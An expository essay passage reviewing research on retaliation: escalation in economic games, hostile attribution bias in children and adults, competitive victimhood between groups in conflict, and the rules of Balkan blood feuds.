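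Support from other games is mixed. *An Experimental Study of Asymmetric Reciprocity* cites an experiment by Theo Offerman (2002), in which people were more likely to cut the payoff of someone who had meant to hurt them than to raise the payoff of someone who had meant to help them. *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games* found nearly the opposite in two studies, with consistent evidence that people repaid kindness but no consistent evidence that they repaid unkindness.

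*Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* used games in communities at four field sites to measure how closely two people's treatment of each other matched, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The figure for giving was between 0.61 and 0.72 across the sites, while the figure for taking was lower at every site, between 0.21 and 0.53. People therefore answered taking with taking, but matched it less closely than they matched gifts, and the figures don't show whether they tended to take more or less than was taken from them. The same pairs were also more likely to regard each other as selfish (0.59 to 0.66) than as generous (0.30 to 0.57). The role-based account would predict that two people each see the other as the selfish one, but this would also happen if both were right.

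People seem to distinguish degrees of selfishness more finely than degrees of generosity. Klein, Grossmann and colleagues (2015), in *It pays to be nice, but not really nice*, describe earlier American research in which people judged selfish acts by how selfish they were but distinguished less between generous acts of different sizes. Their own study reports a similar asymmetry in reputations across seven countries. A victim would then notice a small increase in taking, while a small increase in kindness might go unnoticed. Victims can also retaliate against someone other than the person who took from them. Umetani, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023), in *Individuals reciprocate negative actions revealing negative upstream reciprocity*, studied people who had lost something to one player and could take from another, and their title reports that people do pass the harm on.

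### Escalation in some countries and not in others

The most direct check on Keysar's alternating game was a comparison of cultures. In the first experiment of *Culture and Patterns of Reciprocity*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2021) paired 260 students at a university in the south-western United States and 204 at one in Singapore, always with a partner from the same university. Each pair played either the giving game or the taking game. Every decision concerned a fresh 100 points, worth $2 in the local currency, and the players kept what they earned. Each player made one decision per round for four rounds, without knowing how many rounds there would be.

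In the taking game, the Singaporean pairs took more from each other as the rounds went on, while the 50 American pairs showed no trend (p = 0.996). In the giving game, the Americans grew steadily more generous and the Singaporeans' giving stayed level.

A second experiment, with 154 American and 128 Hong Kong students, ran for eight rounds. The Americans again gave more over time, while their taking stayed constant. The Hong Kong pairs took more over time, though this increase fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059), and their giving did not change.

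Deng and colleagues attribute this to what people attend to. People with a promotion focus look for gains and opportunities, while those with a prevention focus look out for losses and obligations. On nine-point scales, American pairs scored higher on promotion focus than Hong Kong pairs (7.47 against 6.95) and lower on prevention focus (5.44 against 5.86). Promotion focus was associated with feeling happy and prevention focus with feeling anxious. The team argue that happy people notice and amplify kindness, while anxious people notice and amplify harm. The players reported these feelings only after the game, so a bad game could have caused the anxiety. But in a third experiment, the researchers induced one focus or the other in 159 people from a single culture and found the same pattern, which suggests that state of mind matters more than country.

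This explanation leaves the conflict with Keysar unresolved. His players were also in the United States, but their taking escalated and their giving did not, the reverse of what Deng's American students did twice. Real stakes can't explain the difference, because Keysar's players in downtown Chicago also kept their money. One of the two American results may be due to chance or to some detail of how the game was run. Until someone finds out which, the claim that taking tends to escalate holds for some groups of players and not for others.

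The American pairs matter more to the general argument than the Asian pairs. If people everywhere weigh a taking more heavily when they suffer it than when they do it, and if that is enough to make them take more in return, then the American pairs should have escalated. Either they felt no gap in this game, or they felt one and held back, as Elshout's avengers may also have done.

Deng's measure is also coarser than an escalation ratio. The team averaged what the two players took in each round, so a rising average shows that a pair took more over time, but not that each player took more than the other had just taken. Their explanation of why anxious players escalate doesn't rely on the size of the harm. They argue that people in a bad mood overestimate how likely bad events are, feel threatened, and see their surroundings as a problem, so they strike back to make themselves safer.

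## The view that ambiguous harm is read as deliberate

The American psychologist Kenneth Dodge has argued for more than forty years that much retaliation is a response to harm that was not intended. For example, a boy who is bumped from behind in a crowded corridor may decide it was deliberate and shove back. He may judge the force of the bump correctly but be wrong about why it happened. Hostile attribution bias, the tendency to read ambiguous harm as deliberate, makes this mistake more likely. On the role-based account, anyone who is harmed has to guess at the other person's motives. Dodge wanted to know why some people guess worse than others and retaliate more often.

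Dodge came to the idea after an experiment failed. In the 1970s, some psychologists suspected that aggressive children can't see things from another person's position. In *Children's Defensive Mindset*, Dodge (2024) recalls trying to teach this skill to aggressive 12-year-old boys whom their classmates rejected, using video cameras to show them what other children saw during real encounters. By the end of the school year, the training had made no difference to their behaviour. He later concluded that such children are good at spotting hostility but find it hard to believe that someone means no harm.

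### A puzzle wrecked in three ways

Dodge (1980), in *Social cognition and children's aggressive behavior*, studied boys aged 7 to 12, and their teachers and classmates considered half of them aggressive. Each boy worked on a puzzle, competing for a prize against a boy in the next room. During a break, he heard a recording over an intercom that he took to be his rival looking at his puzzle. Some boys heard the rival say in a hostile voice that he would mess the puzzle up, then a crash. Others heard him offer to add a few pieces, then a crash, then a protest that he hadn't meant to drop it. The rest heard him say only that the boy had got a lot done, then a pause and a crash.

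Every boy lost his puzzle and his chance of the prize, so only the apparent intention differed. Dodge then left each boy alone with the rival's half-finished puzzle and secretly filmed him. After the deliberate crash, 47% of the aggressive boys and 40% of the others retaliated, while nobody retaliated after the accident. The gap between the groups was wider when the intention was unclear, with 20% of the aggressive boys retaliating and 7% of the others.

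Dodge randomly assigned each boy a recording, so the gap between 0% and more than 40% is good evidence that a belief about intention can cause retaliation. The evidence about aggressive boys is weaker. Dodge writes that after the ambiguous crash these boys responded as if the rival had been hostile, but they retaliated less than half as often as they did when he really was.

He also asked boys to imagine ambiguous events, such as a classmate spilling milk on their lap. They said they would retaliate 60% of the time when they thought the classmate had meant it, and 26% of the time when they thought he hadn't. The aggressive boys saw hostile intent in 25% of cases and the others in 17%. If both groups retaliated at those rates, the aggressive boys would do so in about 35% of cases and the others in about 32%, so reading intentions differently would make the aggressive boys only slightly more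 likely to retaliate.

In a later study, *It's not just what you say, it's how you say it too*, adolescents judged comments that varied in content and tone of voice. The more aggressive adolescents heard more hostility in ambiguous comments spoken in a neutral tone.

### From the crash to the reply

Dodge proposed a general model of how people respond to such events in 1986 and developed it with Nicki Crick in 1994. In this model, called social information processing, people go through a series of mental steps before they act. Suppose Tom hears a crash, turns round and sees Ana standing over the pieces of his mug.

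He notices only part of what happens. He may look at her face and see that she is startled, or look up only as she leaves and hear her apologise over her shoulder. Children differ in what catches their attention. In an experiment that Dodge describes, boys aged four and five watched puppets fight or share on a screen and pressed a button whenever a red light came on in the corner. The boys whose responses slowed most during the fights were also the most physically aggressive in the playground.

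Hostile attribution bias then affects how Tom interprets what he noticed. The mug may have slipped, or Ana may have been careless with it because it was his, or she may have broken it on purpose. His memory of the two things she took earlier in the month will make him more likely to choose one of the worse explanations.

His interpretation produces an emotion and a goal. He might want the mug replaced, to stay on good terms with her, or to get even. When aggressive children watched videos of a child being provoked, their heart rates rose more than other children's and took longer to settle.

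Next Tom thinks of things he could do, such as asking for a new mug, saying nothing or keeping a phone message to himself. Reid Fontaine and Dodge suggested that, for each response, people multiply how likely they think each consequence is by how much they care about it, add up the results, and choose a response that meets some minimum standard. If nothing meets the standard, he may lower it and accept something he has already rejected. Tiredness, drink and anger also lower it. Finally he acts, with more or less skill, and his memory of what happens affects how he interprets the next crash.

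According to the model, a hostile reading alone doesn't produce retaliation. Dodge and Judy Garber compared aggressive children with depressed ones and found that both groups often saw hostile intent. The aggressive children thought retaliating was a good response and easy to do. The depressed children thought it was a bad response, suspected they had caused the trouble themselves, and preferred to withdraw.

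Aggression is also not always a response to a perceived wrong; a robber, for example, may have no grievance against the victim. When Dodge and John Coie observed boys in play groups, hostile attribution correlated weakly with angry reactions (r = 0.20) and hardly at all with aggression aimed at getting something (r = 0.05).

### How strong the link is

Orobio de Castro, Veerman and colleagues (2002), in *Hostile attribution of intent and aggressive behavior*, conducted a meta-analysis of the early research on children and found a link between hostile attribution and aggression of d = 0.35. The statistic *d* measures a difference relative to how much people ordinarily vary. Verhoef, Alsem and colleagues (2019), in *Hostile Intent Attribution and Aggressive Behavior in Children Revisited*, added 75 newer studies, for a total of 111 with 29,272 participants, and found almost the same link, d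 = 0.33. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen aggressive child would show more of the bias than a randomly chosen non-aggressive one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no link.

The link is real but small. Verhoef and colleagues found it in the expected direction in 186 of 219 results. The unpublished results were if anything stronger than the published ones, so journals' preference for positive findings probably didn't create the link. Results varied a good deal between studies, and some found no link. In *Attributional and attentional bias in children with conduct problems and callous-unemotional traits*, children whose only diagnosis was conduct problems showed no more of the bias than typical children.

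The link was strongest, at 1.33, when a real child provoked the participant face to face, but this figure comes from two studies with 57 children in total. Verhoef and colleagues conclude that the bias matters more when people are emotionally involved. That sounds plausible, but their other figures don't fit it. Stories that children read to themselves gave 0.44 and videos only 0.23, although videos are presumably more gripping. A computer game against a supposed opponent gave 0.36, but that comes from a single study and could be chance.

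The severity of the children's problems mattered more consistently. The link was 0.27 in ordinary samples, 0.39 among children chosen for extreme aggression scores and 0.48 among those referred to clinics. It was twice as strong for aggressive children whose peers rejected them (0.61) as for aggressive children in general (0.30). It didn't depend on whether the child knew the person who provoked him, or on how many of the children had attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. The team couldn't separate the effects of these factors because they tended to occur together in the same studies.

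One of their null results seems to count against Dodge, but it is a weak test of whether hostile readings matter less to a bully than to someone who thinks he is defending himself. The link between hostile readings and aggression was about as strong for aggression in general (0.33) as for aggression in reaction to a provocation (0.36). But where a study reported reactive and calculated aggression separately, the team used only the reactive scores, so they were comparing retaliation with a mixture that includes retaliation.

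### Children in nine countries

Most of this research compares aggressive children with others in the same place. In *Hostile attributional bias and aggressive behavior in global context* (2015), Dodge, Malone and colleagues followed 1,299 children from 12 groups in nine countries for four years, starting at about age eight. The groups included children in Jinan in China, Zarqa in Jordan and Kisumu in Kenya, and Black, white and Hispanic children in Durham, North Carolina. In the third year, each child imagined ten ambiguous provocations, such as being bumped from behind by another child into a puddle while wearing new shoes. For each one, they said whether it was an accident or on purpose, and chose what they would do.

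The clearest result comes from comparing the same child on different occasions. Children predicted that they would respond aggressively 19.6% of the time when they thought the act was deliberate and 3.7% of the time when they thought it was an accident. This pattern held in all 12 groups. Children saw 38.5% of the acts as deliberate. These acts accounted for about three quarters of the aggression they predicted, though they predicted no aggression in response to about four in five of them.

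Dodge and colleagues found that children with a stronger bias than other children reported more aggression of their own in the third and fourth years, after adjusting for their aggression in the second. The bias did not reliably predict their mothers' reports of the children's aggression. Both the bias and the self-reported aggression were measured from the children's answers, so some of the link between them may come from how a child answers questions. Earlier aggression also predicted later bias, and the team think that each increases the other.

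The groups differed widely. Children in Jinan saw 17% of the acts as deliberate, and children in Zarqa saw 54% that way. These differences accounted for only part of the variation between groups in aggressive behaviour. Children in Manila had the second-lowest bias of the 12 groups but were among the most aggressive by their own and their mothers' reports. Children in Kisumu were close to average in how much hostility they saw, but they predicted that they would hit back in 28% of the stories, far more than any other group. Their views on retaliation may have mattered more than how they read intentions, which is consistent with the model.

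### Adults and the questionnaires

Researchers often use the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire with adults. *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire* (Lyu, Combs and colleagues, 2025) describes it as 15 short scenes, of which five are plainly deliberate, five accidental and five ambiguous. In one, you walk past a group of teenagers and hear them laugh. People write down why the others acted as they did and what they themselves would do about it, and they rate how deliberate the act was, how angry it made them and how much they blame the person. Trained raters then score the written answers for hostility and aggression. Including all three kinds of scene lets researchers distinguish people who assume malice when intent is unclear from people who see it even in accidents.

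An older alternative, the Cook–Medley Hostility Scale, asks people whether 50 statements are true of them. It depends on people knowing their own habits, but someone who routinely misreads others may sincerely think those others are hostile.

People with schizophrenia and people with brain injuries tend to score higher on the ambiguous-intentions questionnaire. Higher scores are associated with anger and aggression, but also with paranoia, anxiety and depression, so an adult who readily sees hostility in others may avoid people instead of fighting them. Scoring the written answers takes time, which has limited the size of these studies. Lyu and colleagues trained two language models on half the answers from 85 people with brain injuries and 85 without, and the models' scores for the other half agreed well with the human raters'. The study did not test how the models themselves interpret motives.

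Dodge cites a 2019 review by Tuente, Bogaerts and Veling as evidence that adults show the same robust, moderate link with aggression. But he describes the results for children in the same words, and 0.33 is close to the figure that Verhoef and colleagues give for a small effect. The adult questionnaires also have the same limit as the children's stories, because people don't always do what they write they would do about a group of laughing teenagers.

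### Changing how people read intentions

In the puzzle experiment, a boy who heard that the crash was an accident did not retaliate. Dodge's theory also implies that changing a person's habits of interpretation should make him less aggressive in general, which is harder to test. Dodge and colleagues cite a 1993 programme by Cynthia Hudley and Sandra Graham that reduced hostile attributions and aggressive behaviour among African American boys.

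The most ambitious attempt is Fast Track, which Dodge and other researchers began with aggressive six-year-olds, assigned at random to the programme or a comparison group. By Dodge's account, those in the programme became less prone to read others' actions as hostile and behaved better, and twenty years later they had lower rates of crime and mental disorder and were more likely to have married. When some of them later played a computer game in which a fictitious opponent kept stealing their points, their testosterone rose less than the comparison group's and they took fewer points back.

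Random assignment makes it likely that Fast Track caused these improvements, but it cannot show that changes in interpretation did. The programme also drew on studies of parenting, schoolwork and friendship, so it may have worked in other ways. Dodge relies on a statistical analysis in which changes in how children processed social information accounted for much of the benefit, but those changes were not randomly assigned. If calmer parents made a child both more trusting and less aggressive, the analysis could wrongly attribute the drop in aggression to trust.

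Narrower training would isolate the cause better, but its effects on aggression often seem limited, according to the research summary in *Association between free thyroxine and aggression*. *Reducing Aggressive Children's Hostile Attributions* (2019) suggests this is because the habit may be rigid in children referred to clinics, many of whom have a history of bad experiences with other people. The habit's link with aggression is strongest in these children.

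### A bias or an accurate lesson

"Bias" may also be the wrong word when a person has a history of bad experiences. Dodge describes greeting Rocky, a 12-year-old he was treating on a psychiatric ward, by tapping him on the shoulder from behind. Rocky spun round and punched him in the stomach, then apologised and explained, "You can't be too careful around here." Rocky misread the tap, but he may have been right that the ward called for caution.

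Whether someone sees too much hostility in others depends on how much there is. If half of all unexplained shoves at a school are deliberate, a child who suspects half of them is well calibrated, and one who suspects fewer is too trusting. The imagined events in these studies have no correct answer, because the researchers wrote them to be ambiguous. And since Dodge's international team didn't measure how often children in Zarqa and Jinan harm one another on purpose, their figures of 54% and 17% cannot show which children, if any, were misjudging their peers.

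Some evidence suggests that children learn the habit from how others treat them. The evidence on abuse is mixed. *A Systematic Review of the Evidence for Impaired Cognitive Theory of Mind* reports that three of seven studies found the bias in maltreated children. In one sample, though, difficulties in reading others explained a third of the effect of abuse on later aggression. Children who don't start out in a hostile environment can also create one. Nature Middle East (2015) reported that other people begin to react badly to an aggressive child, which confirms his low opinion of them.

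The best evidence of real error comes from videos in which Dodge and his colleagues made the intention clear. Aggressive children were better than others at recognising hostile acts and worse at recognising well-meant ones. A readiness to accuse would produce both results, even without the skill at spotting hostility that Dodge credits them with, because a child who called every act hostile would recognise all the hostile ones and none of the others. That readiness could still be sensible for a child in danger, if missing a real attack is worse for him than accusing an innocent person.

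The aggressive boys in the 1980 study also saw more hostile intent than the other boys did when the classmate in the story was known to be gentle, which is hard to defend as accurate learning about that classmate. Other errors aren't confined to aggressive children. In *Racial and behavioral cues in Black and White children's perceptions*, Sagar and Schofield showed ambiguous acts to 40 Black and 40 white sixth-grade boys. Both groups rated the acts as meaner and more threatening when a Black person did them than when a white person did.

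The dispute matters for treatment. Training a child to give people the benefit of the doubt should prevent some fights if his suspicions are wrong. If they are right, the training may leave him less able to defend himself, and making his school safer would be the better remedy.

### Why the harm was done and how large it was

Hostile attribution bias concerns the intent behind a harm, while the magnitude gap concerns its size. Tom could value his mug correctly but wrongly believe that Ana smashed it on purpose, or he could know that it slipped and still exaggerate the loss. Proof that it slipped would correct only the first mistake.

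No boy in the puzzle experiment retaliated for an obvious accident, so whether a victim thinks the harm was deliberate may determine whether he retaliates at all, and the magnitude gap would then affect how much harm he does in return. This is partly a guess, because in these studies Dodge recorded whether children retaliated, or said they would, but not whether they did more harm than they had suffered.

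Suppose Ana accidentally does Tom a harm of 10, which he feels as 11, and he thinks a deliberate harm deserves retaliation one and a half times what he feels, to answer the insult. If he knows it was an accident, he may do nothing. If he thinks it was deliberate, he will return 16.5, of which 1.5 comes from the magnitude gap and the rest from his mistake about her intent. If believing that a harm was deliberate also makes it feel larger, he will return even more.

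Ana knows that the mug slipped, so she sees no offence that Tom could be retaliating for. Under tit-for-tat, Tom's one misreading is enough to start a run of retaliation. Ana can continue it without any bias, because Tom withheld the phone message on purpose and she is right to conclude that he meant to hurt her.

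## The view that groups compete over who has suffered more

Tom took revenge on Ana because she broke his mug, but in a conflict between groups, people often retaliate for harm they did not personally suffer, against people who did not cause it. They rely on a shared story of what their group has endured, and the other group usually tells a different one. Competitive victimhood, the claim to have suffered more than the other side, makes it hard for both groups to accept that they are even.

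Noor, Brown and Prentice (2008), in *Precursors and mediators of Intergroup Reconciliation in Northern Ireland*, developed the idea that groups compete over who has suffered more from the conflict in Northern Ireland, where nearly 4,000 people died in a population of 1.7 million. They combined two earlier observations, that groups tend to compete with each other and that after long violence both sides tend to feel like victims, even if one has more power. People there already had a word, "what-aboutry", for answering any mention of the harm their side had done by bringing up the harm it had suffered.

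Competitive victimhood could produce escalation even if both groups want only equal losses. Suppose each has lost 64 people, and each counts its own dead in full but the other side's at four fifths, perhaps because it thinks some of them deserved it. The first group counts the other's losses as about 51, so it kills 16 more people to make the losses equal. The second group has now lost 80, and by its own count it has to kill 36 to do the same. The first then has to kill 45. Both groups know how many people have died, and each is trying to equalize total losses rather than answer the last attack. This example is hypothetical, and researchers on competitive victimhood have mostly measured attitudes, so they can't show whether groups retaliate in this way.

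### Measuring the claim

Noor, Brown and Prentice surveyed 318 Northern Irish undergraduates in 2004. 181 identified as Catholic and 137 as Protestant. The students rated their agreement with five statements on a scale from 1 to 7. One was that "more harm has been done to my community than to the other community" during the Troubles, the local name for the conflict. Another was that victims in their community had received too little attention compared with victims in the other. A third was reversed, so students who felt their community had suffered more would disagree with it.

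The researchers define competitive victimhood as an effort to claim that one's own group has suffered more, but these statements measure whether students believe it has. A student could agree with all of them without ever arguing the point, and she could also agree because they are true.

### Why a group would want to be the victim

Noor, Shnabel and colleagues (2012) argue in *When Suffering Begets Suffering*, a review of the research, that being a victim has advantages, even though people associate it with weakness and humiliation. In the first decades after the Second World War, for example, many Israelis didn't want the Holocaust to be part of their identity because it didn't fit their image of a free and daring "new Israeli".

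On this view, one reason groups compete over who has suffered more is to defend themselves morally. People tend to sort those involved in a wrong into the one who did it and the one who suffered it, as if nobody could be both. In one experiment, people held a man less responsible for stealing a car if they had read that he was genetically sensitive to pain, which has nothing to do with car theft. A group that establishes itself as the victim may likewise escape some of the blame for what it has done, and may also avoid feeling guilty or paying compensation.

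The claim also helps hold a group together, because stories of what an older generation endured create a bond with younger members who did not live through it. Leaders can use that bond to win support for violence. In Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia, they revived memories of mistreatment, some from before colonial rule or from the Ottoman Empire, to persuade people that another attack was coming and that they should strike first. Groups can therefore use the claim to justify a first attack as well as retaliation.

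Groups in conflict also want help from outsiders, and outsiders seem to care whether victims are innocent. Bystanders gave less to victims of civil war and other violence between groups than to victims of natural disasters, because they thought the victims of violence were to blame for their own suffering. A group at war therefore has a reason to show that it is not to blame for what it has suffered.

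Noor and colleagues include the magnitude gap among the causes of competitive victimhood. They expect that learning the other side's view may make the competition worse. Members of the victimised group find that their enemies don't think the harm was very serious, so they press their case harder. Members of the perpetrating group think the victims are exaggerating, so they describe their own suffering in response.

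### Power for victims and acceptance for perpetrators

The psychologists Nurit Shnabel and Arie Nadler explain why both sides want recognition even when it is clear who did what. In their needs-based model, being harmed deprives victims of power and control, which they want to regain. Perpetrators want to be accepted again by people who may no longer regard them as moral.

Acknowledgement of suffering can meet both needs. If a perpetrator admits the harm he did, he accepts that he owes the victim something, and the victim can decide whether to forgive the debt. If other people recognise what the perpetrator has been through, they may think circumstances drove him to act as he did. A group can have both needs at once. Protestants in Northern Ireland, for example, might want acceptance when they think of attacks by Loyalists, the paramilitaries on their own side, and power when they think of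 attacks by the Irish Republican Army.

The model predicts that the two sides will respond to different messages, and several experiments support this. In one, researchers questioned Arabs and Jews about the killing of Arab civilians by Israeli forces at Kefar Kassem in 1956. Arabs became more willing to reconcile when a Jewish representative gave them a message meant to restore their sense of power, and Jews became more willing when an Arab representative gave them a message of acceptance. Jews and Germans showed the same pattern in response to messages about the Holocaust, with Jews as the victims.

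Revenge is one way for victims to regain power, so under the model an admission of responsibility might make them less inclined to retaliate. However, these experiments measured willingness to reconcile and gave participants no opportunity for revenge. Noor and colleagues also recognise that a group that apologises cannot be sure the other will forgive it. They suggest that groups should first build trust by cooperating on something practical, such as a cleaner environment.

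### How strongly the claim is linked to hostility

In the Northern Irish survey, students who thought their community had suffered more identified with it more strongly and trusted the other community less. Students with that combination of attitudes were less forgiving and more likely to justify their own side's past violence. One statement used to measure forgiveness was "Getting even with the other community for their misdeeds is not important to me", so the result bears on attitudes toward retaliation rather than retaliatory acts.

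The full model, which included identification, trust and empathy, accounted for 37% of the variation in forgiveness and 41% of the variation in justifying violence. With competitive victimhood as the only direct predictor, the model accounted for 17% and 22%, equivalent to correlations of about 0.4 and 0.5 in absolute size. Both links are stronger than the one between hostile attribution bias and aggression in children.

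Halabi and Noor (2020) found that Jewish Israelis who claimed more strongly that their group had suffered more were also more ready to justify violence against Palestinians when the threat to Israelis seemed high. *The psychological desire to be the “true” victim predicts anti-democratic attitudes* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which party supporters in the United States who saw their own side as a primary victim of injustice were more likely to support undermining democratic norms.

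*Collective Victimhood Beliefs and Conflict-Related Attitudes* (Kljajic, Shelef and vanderWilden, 2025) is a meta-analysis of 745 estimates from 103 articles. Its findings suggest that people's descriptions of their own group's suffering may reduce support for conflict when they include other groups' suffering, and may increase support when they exclude it.

Most of this evidence is correlational, so the direction of cause is uncertain. Distrust of the other community may lead people to decide that it has caused more harm. Noor, Brown and Prentice tested this reverse order with the same data, and it fitted almost as well as their own model. They preferred theirs because it accounted for more of the variation, but the comparison was uneven because their model used three attitudes to predict forgiveness directly and the reverse model used only one. They concede that the causes could be circular.

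In an experiment in Chile, Noor and three colleagues recruited supporters of the political Left, which suffered most of the violence under Pinochet's military rule. Some read an invented quotation that presented the Right as the real victims, and others read one that said both sides had suffered. People who identified strongly with the Left were less willing to forgive after the first quotation than after the second. The quotations made no difference to those who identified with it weakly.

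Because the researchers assigned the quotations at random, the difference must be due to what people read, but it may not be due to competition. It is insulting to tell people that the supporters of a regime that tortured and killed members of their group were the true victims, and the insult alone could have made them less forgiving. The experiment also had no group that read nothing about victims, so it's unclear whether the first quotation reduced forgiveness or the second increased it.

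In *The Holocaust, the Socialization of Victimhood and Outgroup Political Attitudes in Israel*, Wayne, Damann and Fachter (2025) surveyed 2,000 Jewish Israelis, half of them direct descendants of Holocaust survivors. A family history of persecution in the Holocaust made surprisingly little difference. They also analysed 98 state-approved school textbooks to see how children learn about past persecution. If people get their sense of victimhood mainly from school and public life, it can spread to those whose families lost nobody.

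### One war seen by two communities

Giving two groups the same account of a harm is the clearest way to find out whether they see it differently. In *Collective Victimhood and Responsibility Attributions*, Zahreddine, Licata and colleagues (2026) did this in Lebanon, where civil war lasted from 1975 to 1990. All the major religious factions committed violence and suffered it on a large scale. An amnesty followed the war, and the country has no official history of it, so each community has kept its own.

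In the first study, 218 Christians and 187 Muslims read eight short texts covering the whole war. They rated from 1 to 10 how much each community was a victim of the war and how responsible each was for it. They also rated the responsibility of outsiders such as Syria and Israel. About half of the participants had a relative who was a victim of the war, and two in five had a relative who had fought in it. A second study, with 338 people, separated reminders of harm the participants' own group had done from reminders of harm it had suffered.

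People who identified strongly with their religious community tended to favour it more, especially when assigning responsibility. Identifying strongly with Lebanon as a whole did little to reduce this. These patterns did not differ significantly between Christians and Muslims. Participants also acknowledged that the other community had suffered, which would not be expected if the two communities were strictly competing for the role of victim.

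In the second study, people who identified strongly with their religious community favoured it after reading about its suffering. They divided responsibility more evenly after reading about harm it had done, although accusations might have been expected to make them more defensive. This suggests that a leader who wants support for retaliation could build it by talking about his own side's dead, as leaders in Rwanda and Yugoslavia did.

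These results may not hold for everyone in Lebanon, because the team recruited the first study's participants through social media and 86% of them had a university degree. Zahreddine and colleagues also cite a comparable finding about a much less symmetrical conflict, that Turks who identified strongly with their nation attributed more of the responsibility for the Armenian genocide to other groups.

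### Attempts to reduce the competition

Encouraging each side to see that both have suffered might reduce this competition, because neither side has to give up its claim to be a victim. In an earlier experiment, Shnabel and her colleagues showed people a text about Israeli and Palestinian losses, written in the style of a well-known newspaper, and those who read it became more forgiving.

Reinhardt and Whitehouse (2025), in *Appeals to shared suffering in the context of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict*, tried a similar message during the Gaza war. In December 2023, 111 Jewish and 48 Muslim Americans watched a speech of just over three minutes by John Alderdice, a politician who took part in the Northern Irish peace process. He said that Israeli and Palestinian mothers feel the same when their children are in agony. Before and after the speech, participants rated their trust in each side,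 their openness to friendship and their sense of being one with each group. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 1.

The average score for the side that participants liked less rose from 0.24 to 0.28. This was a moderate effect by the usual conventions (0.45 standard deviations), but only about four points on a 100-point scale. Three days later, a little over half of the gain remained among those who answered again. In a second study of 361 Americans who were neither Jewish nor Muslim, the score rose from 0.32 to 0.37, and somewhat more than half of the gain remained after three days.

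Everyone in these studies saw the same speech, so there was no comparison group. The researchers can't rule out that people gave the answers they thought were wanted, or that news during the three days affected them. The Jewish and Muslim participants rated their own side lower after three days than at the start, which nobody had predicted. Since the participants were Americans, the effect on people who have lost relatives in the conflict could be quite different.

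Some evidence suggests that competitive victimhood is harder to reduce among the people most affected by a war. Borinca, Stathi and Gkinopoulos (2025), in *Ameliorating War's Shadows*, studied Albanians in Kosovo, where Serbian forces killed about 10,000 Kosovo Albanians and displaced hundreds of thousands in 1998 and 1999. In one experiment with 201 people, they led some to believe that Serbs see Albanians as fully human, and others to believe that Serbs see them as less than human. Competitive victimhood was lower in the first group, but only among people with few disturbing memories of the war. The experiment had no neutral condition, so it can't show whether the first belief lowered competitive victimhood or the second raised it.

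Power seems to matter too. In-Mind's *The victim wars* describes an experiment by Emile Bruneau and Rebecca Saxe in which Israelis who listened actively to a Palestinian became more trusting and more sympathetic to Palestinian suffering. Palestinians who listened to an Israeli did not respond the same way. According to the needs-based model, this would be because members of the weaker group need to be heard more than they need to hear about the stronger group's troubles.

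A shared identity can also fail to make one of the groups more forgiving. In another Northern Irish study that Noor and colleagues review, Catholics and Protestants both identified as "Northern Irish", but stronger identification was linked to more forgiveness only among Catholics. Protestants tended to see "Northern Irish" as nearly the same as Protestant, so the label may not have brought them closer to Catholics.

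In *The rhetorical complexity of competitive and common victimhood in conversational discourse*, McNeill, Pehrson and Stevenson analyse focus groups of Northern Irish victims and argue that every claim of victimhood is strategic, including those that acknowledge other victims. Someone who says that everyone suffered may be trying to make peace or to stop people from asking who was responsible.

### When one side did suffer more

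In many conflicts, one side has suffered much more than the other, and its members would get a high score on the Northern Irish scale just by answering accurately. The word "competitive" is misleading in these cases because it suggests that both sides exaggerate equally. A Kosovo Albanian, for example, has good grounds for saying that his people suffered more than the Serbs in 1998 and 1999. If an experiment persuaded him to agree less with that claim, it might make him more willing to reconcile, but it might also make his view less accurate.

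Noor and colleagues acknowledge that one group may have lost more, but argue that its opponents have suffered too and that neither should dismiss the other's losses. That is a good reason not to dismiss losses, but it doesn't justify treating a true comparison as a bias. Their scale can't distinguish a true comparison from a biased one. Researchers would have to compare people's beliefs with an independent record, such as the counts of Israelis and Palestinians killed.

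Other evidence shows that past events alone do not determine a group's beliefs about who has suffered more. In *Powerful victims*, Bloy, Halperin and colleagues compared a more powerful and a less powerful group, starting during the COVID-19 pandemic. They found that competitive victimhood changed with present threats, even though the past stayed the same. In research on Hindus and Sikhs, those who identified more strongly with their religion recalled fewer incidents of violence by their own group. Even people on the side that suffered more can therefore be biased about how much more.

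Accurate figures might not end the argument, because groups can change what they are comparing. Besides deaths and injuries, Noor and colleagues list material losses, threats to a culture, psychological distress and the injustice of the harm. In Chile, where most of the physical violence was against the Left, the Right could point to the property and power it had lost under the previous government's reforms. Noor and colleagues expect weaker groups to emphasise deaths, which outsiders can count, and stronger groups to emphasise injustice, which outsiders can't count. Their example is the Israeli government's argument that its forces aim at military targets while Hamas aims at civilians. An Israeli who accepts that argument can agree that more Palestinians have died and still think that Israelis have suffered the greater wrong.

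## The view that feuds keep a count and follow rules

In the highlands of Montenegro and northern Albania, where blood feuds continued into the twentieth century, people agreed beforehand on who could take revenge, whom he could kill and how the killing could stop. The usual measure was one life for one life, so a family that lost a man did not have to work out for itself how much revenge was fair. An avenger who counts lives has less need to judge how large a loss feels, and he knows if he takes two for one. On this view, people are wrong to cite blood feuds as the classic example of spiraling retaliation.

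### Who owed blood in Montenegro

The best-known study is *Blood Revenge*, by the American anthropologist Christopher Boehm. According to the anthropologist Keith Otterbein, Boehm did fieldwork among Montenegrins from 1964 to 1966, worked in archives before and afterwards, and used his findings to develop hypotheses about all feuding societies. Boehm thought that Montenegrins used feuding to manage conflict as well as to pursue it.

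Montenegrin households belonged to clans, and clans belonged to tribes. For centuries no central power could reliably punish a killer, so the victim's clan did. If a man killed someone from another clan, his own clan owed a blood debt. The victim's clan could collect it by killing him or one of his male relatives, preferably a brother. A clan could not owe blood to itself, so its members did not feud with each other. A clan usually had no claim if one of its members was caught murdering or stealing and killed on the spot.

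In *First My Brother, Then a Blood-Taker, Then My Brother Forever*, Ergaver (2017) reconstructs the rules from Albanian customary codes, a nineteenth-century survey of Montenegrin custom and surviving peace treaties. Feuding clans were not to harm women, children or old people, or to poison water that both sides used. In *The Feuding Spectrum*, the historian Edward Muir (2017) adds that the Kanun, the customary law of the Albanian highlands, exempted priests. An avenger also had to follow rules about when and where to shoot, how to lay out the body and how to notify the community.

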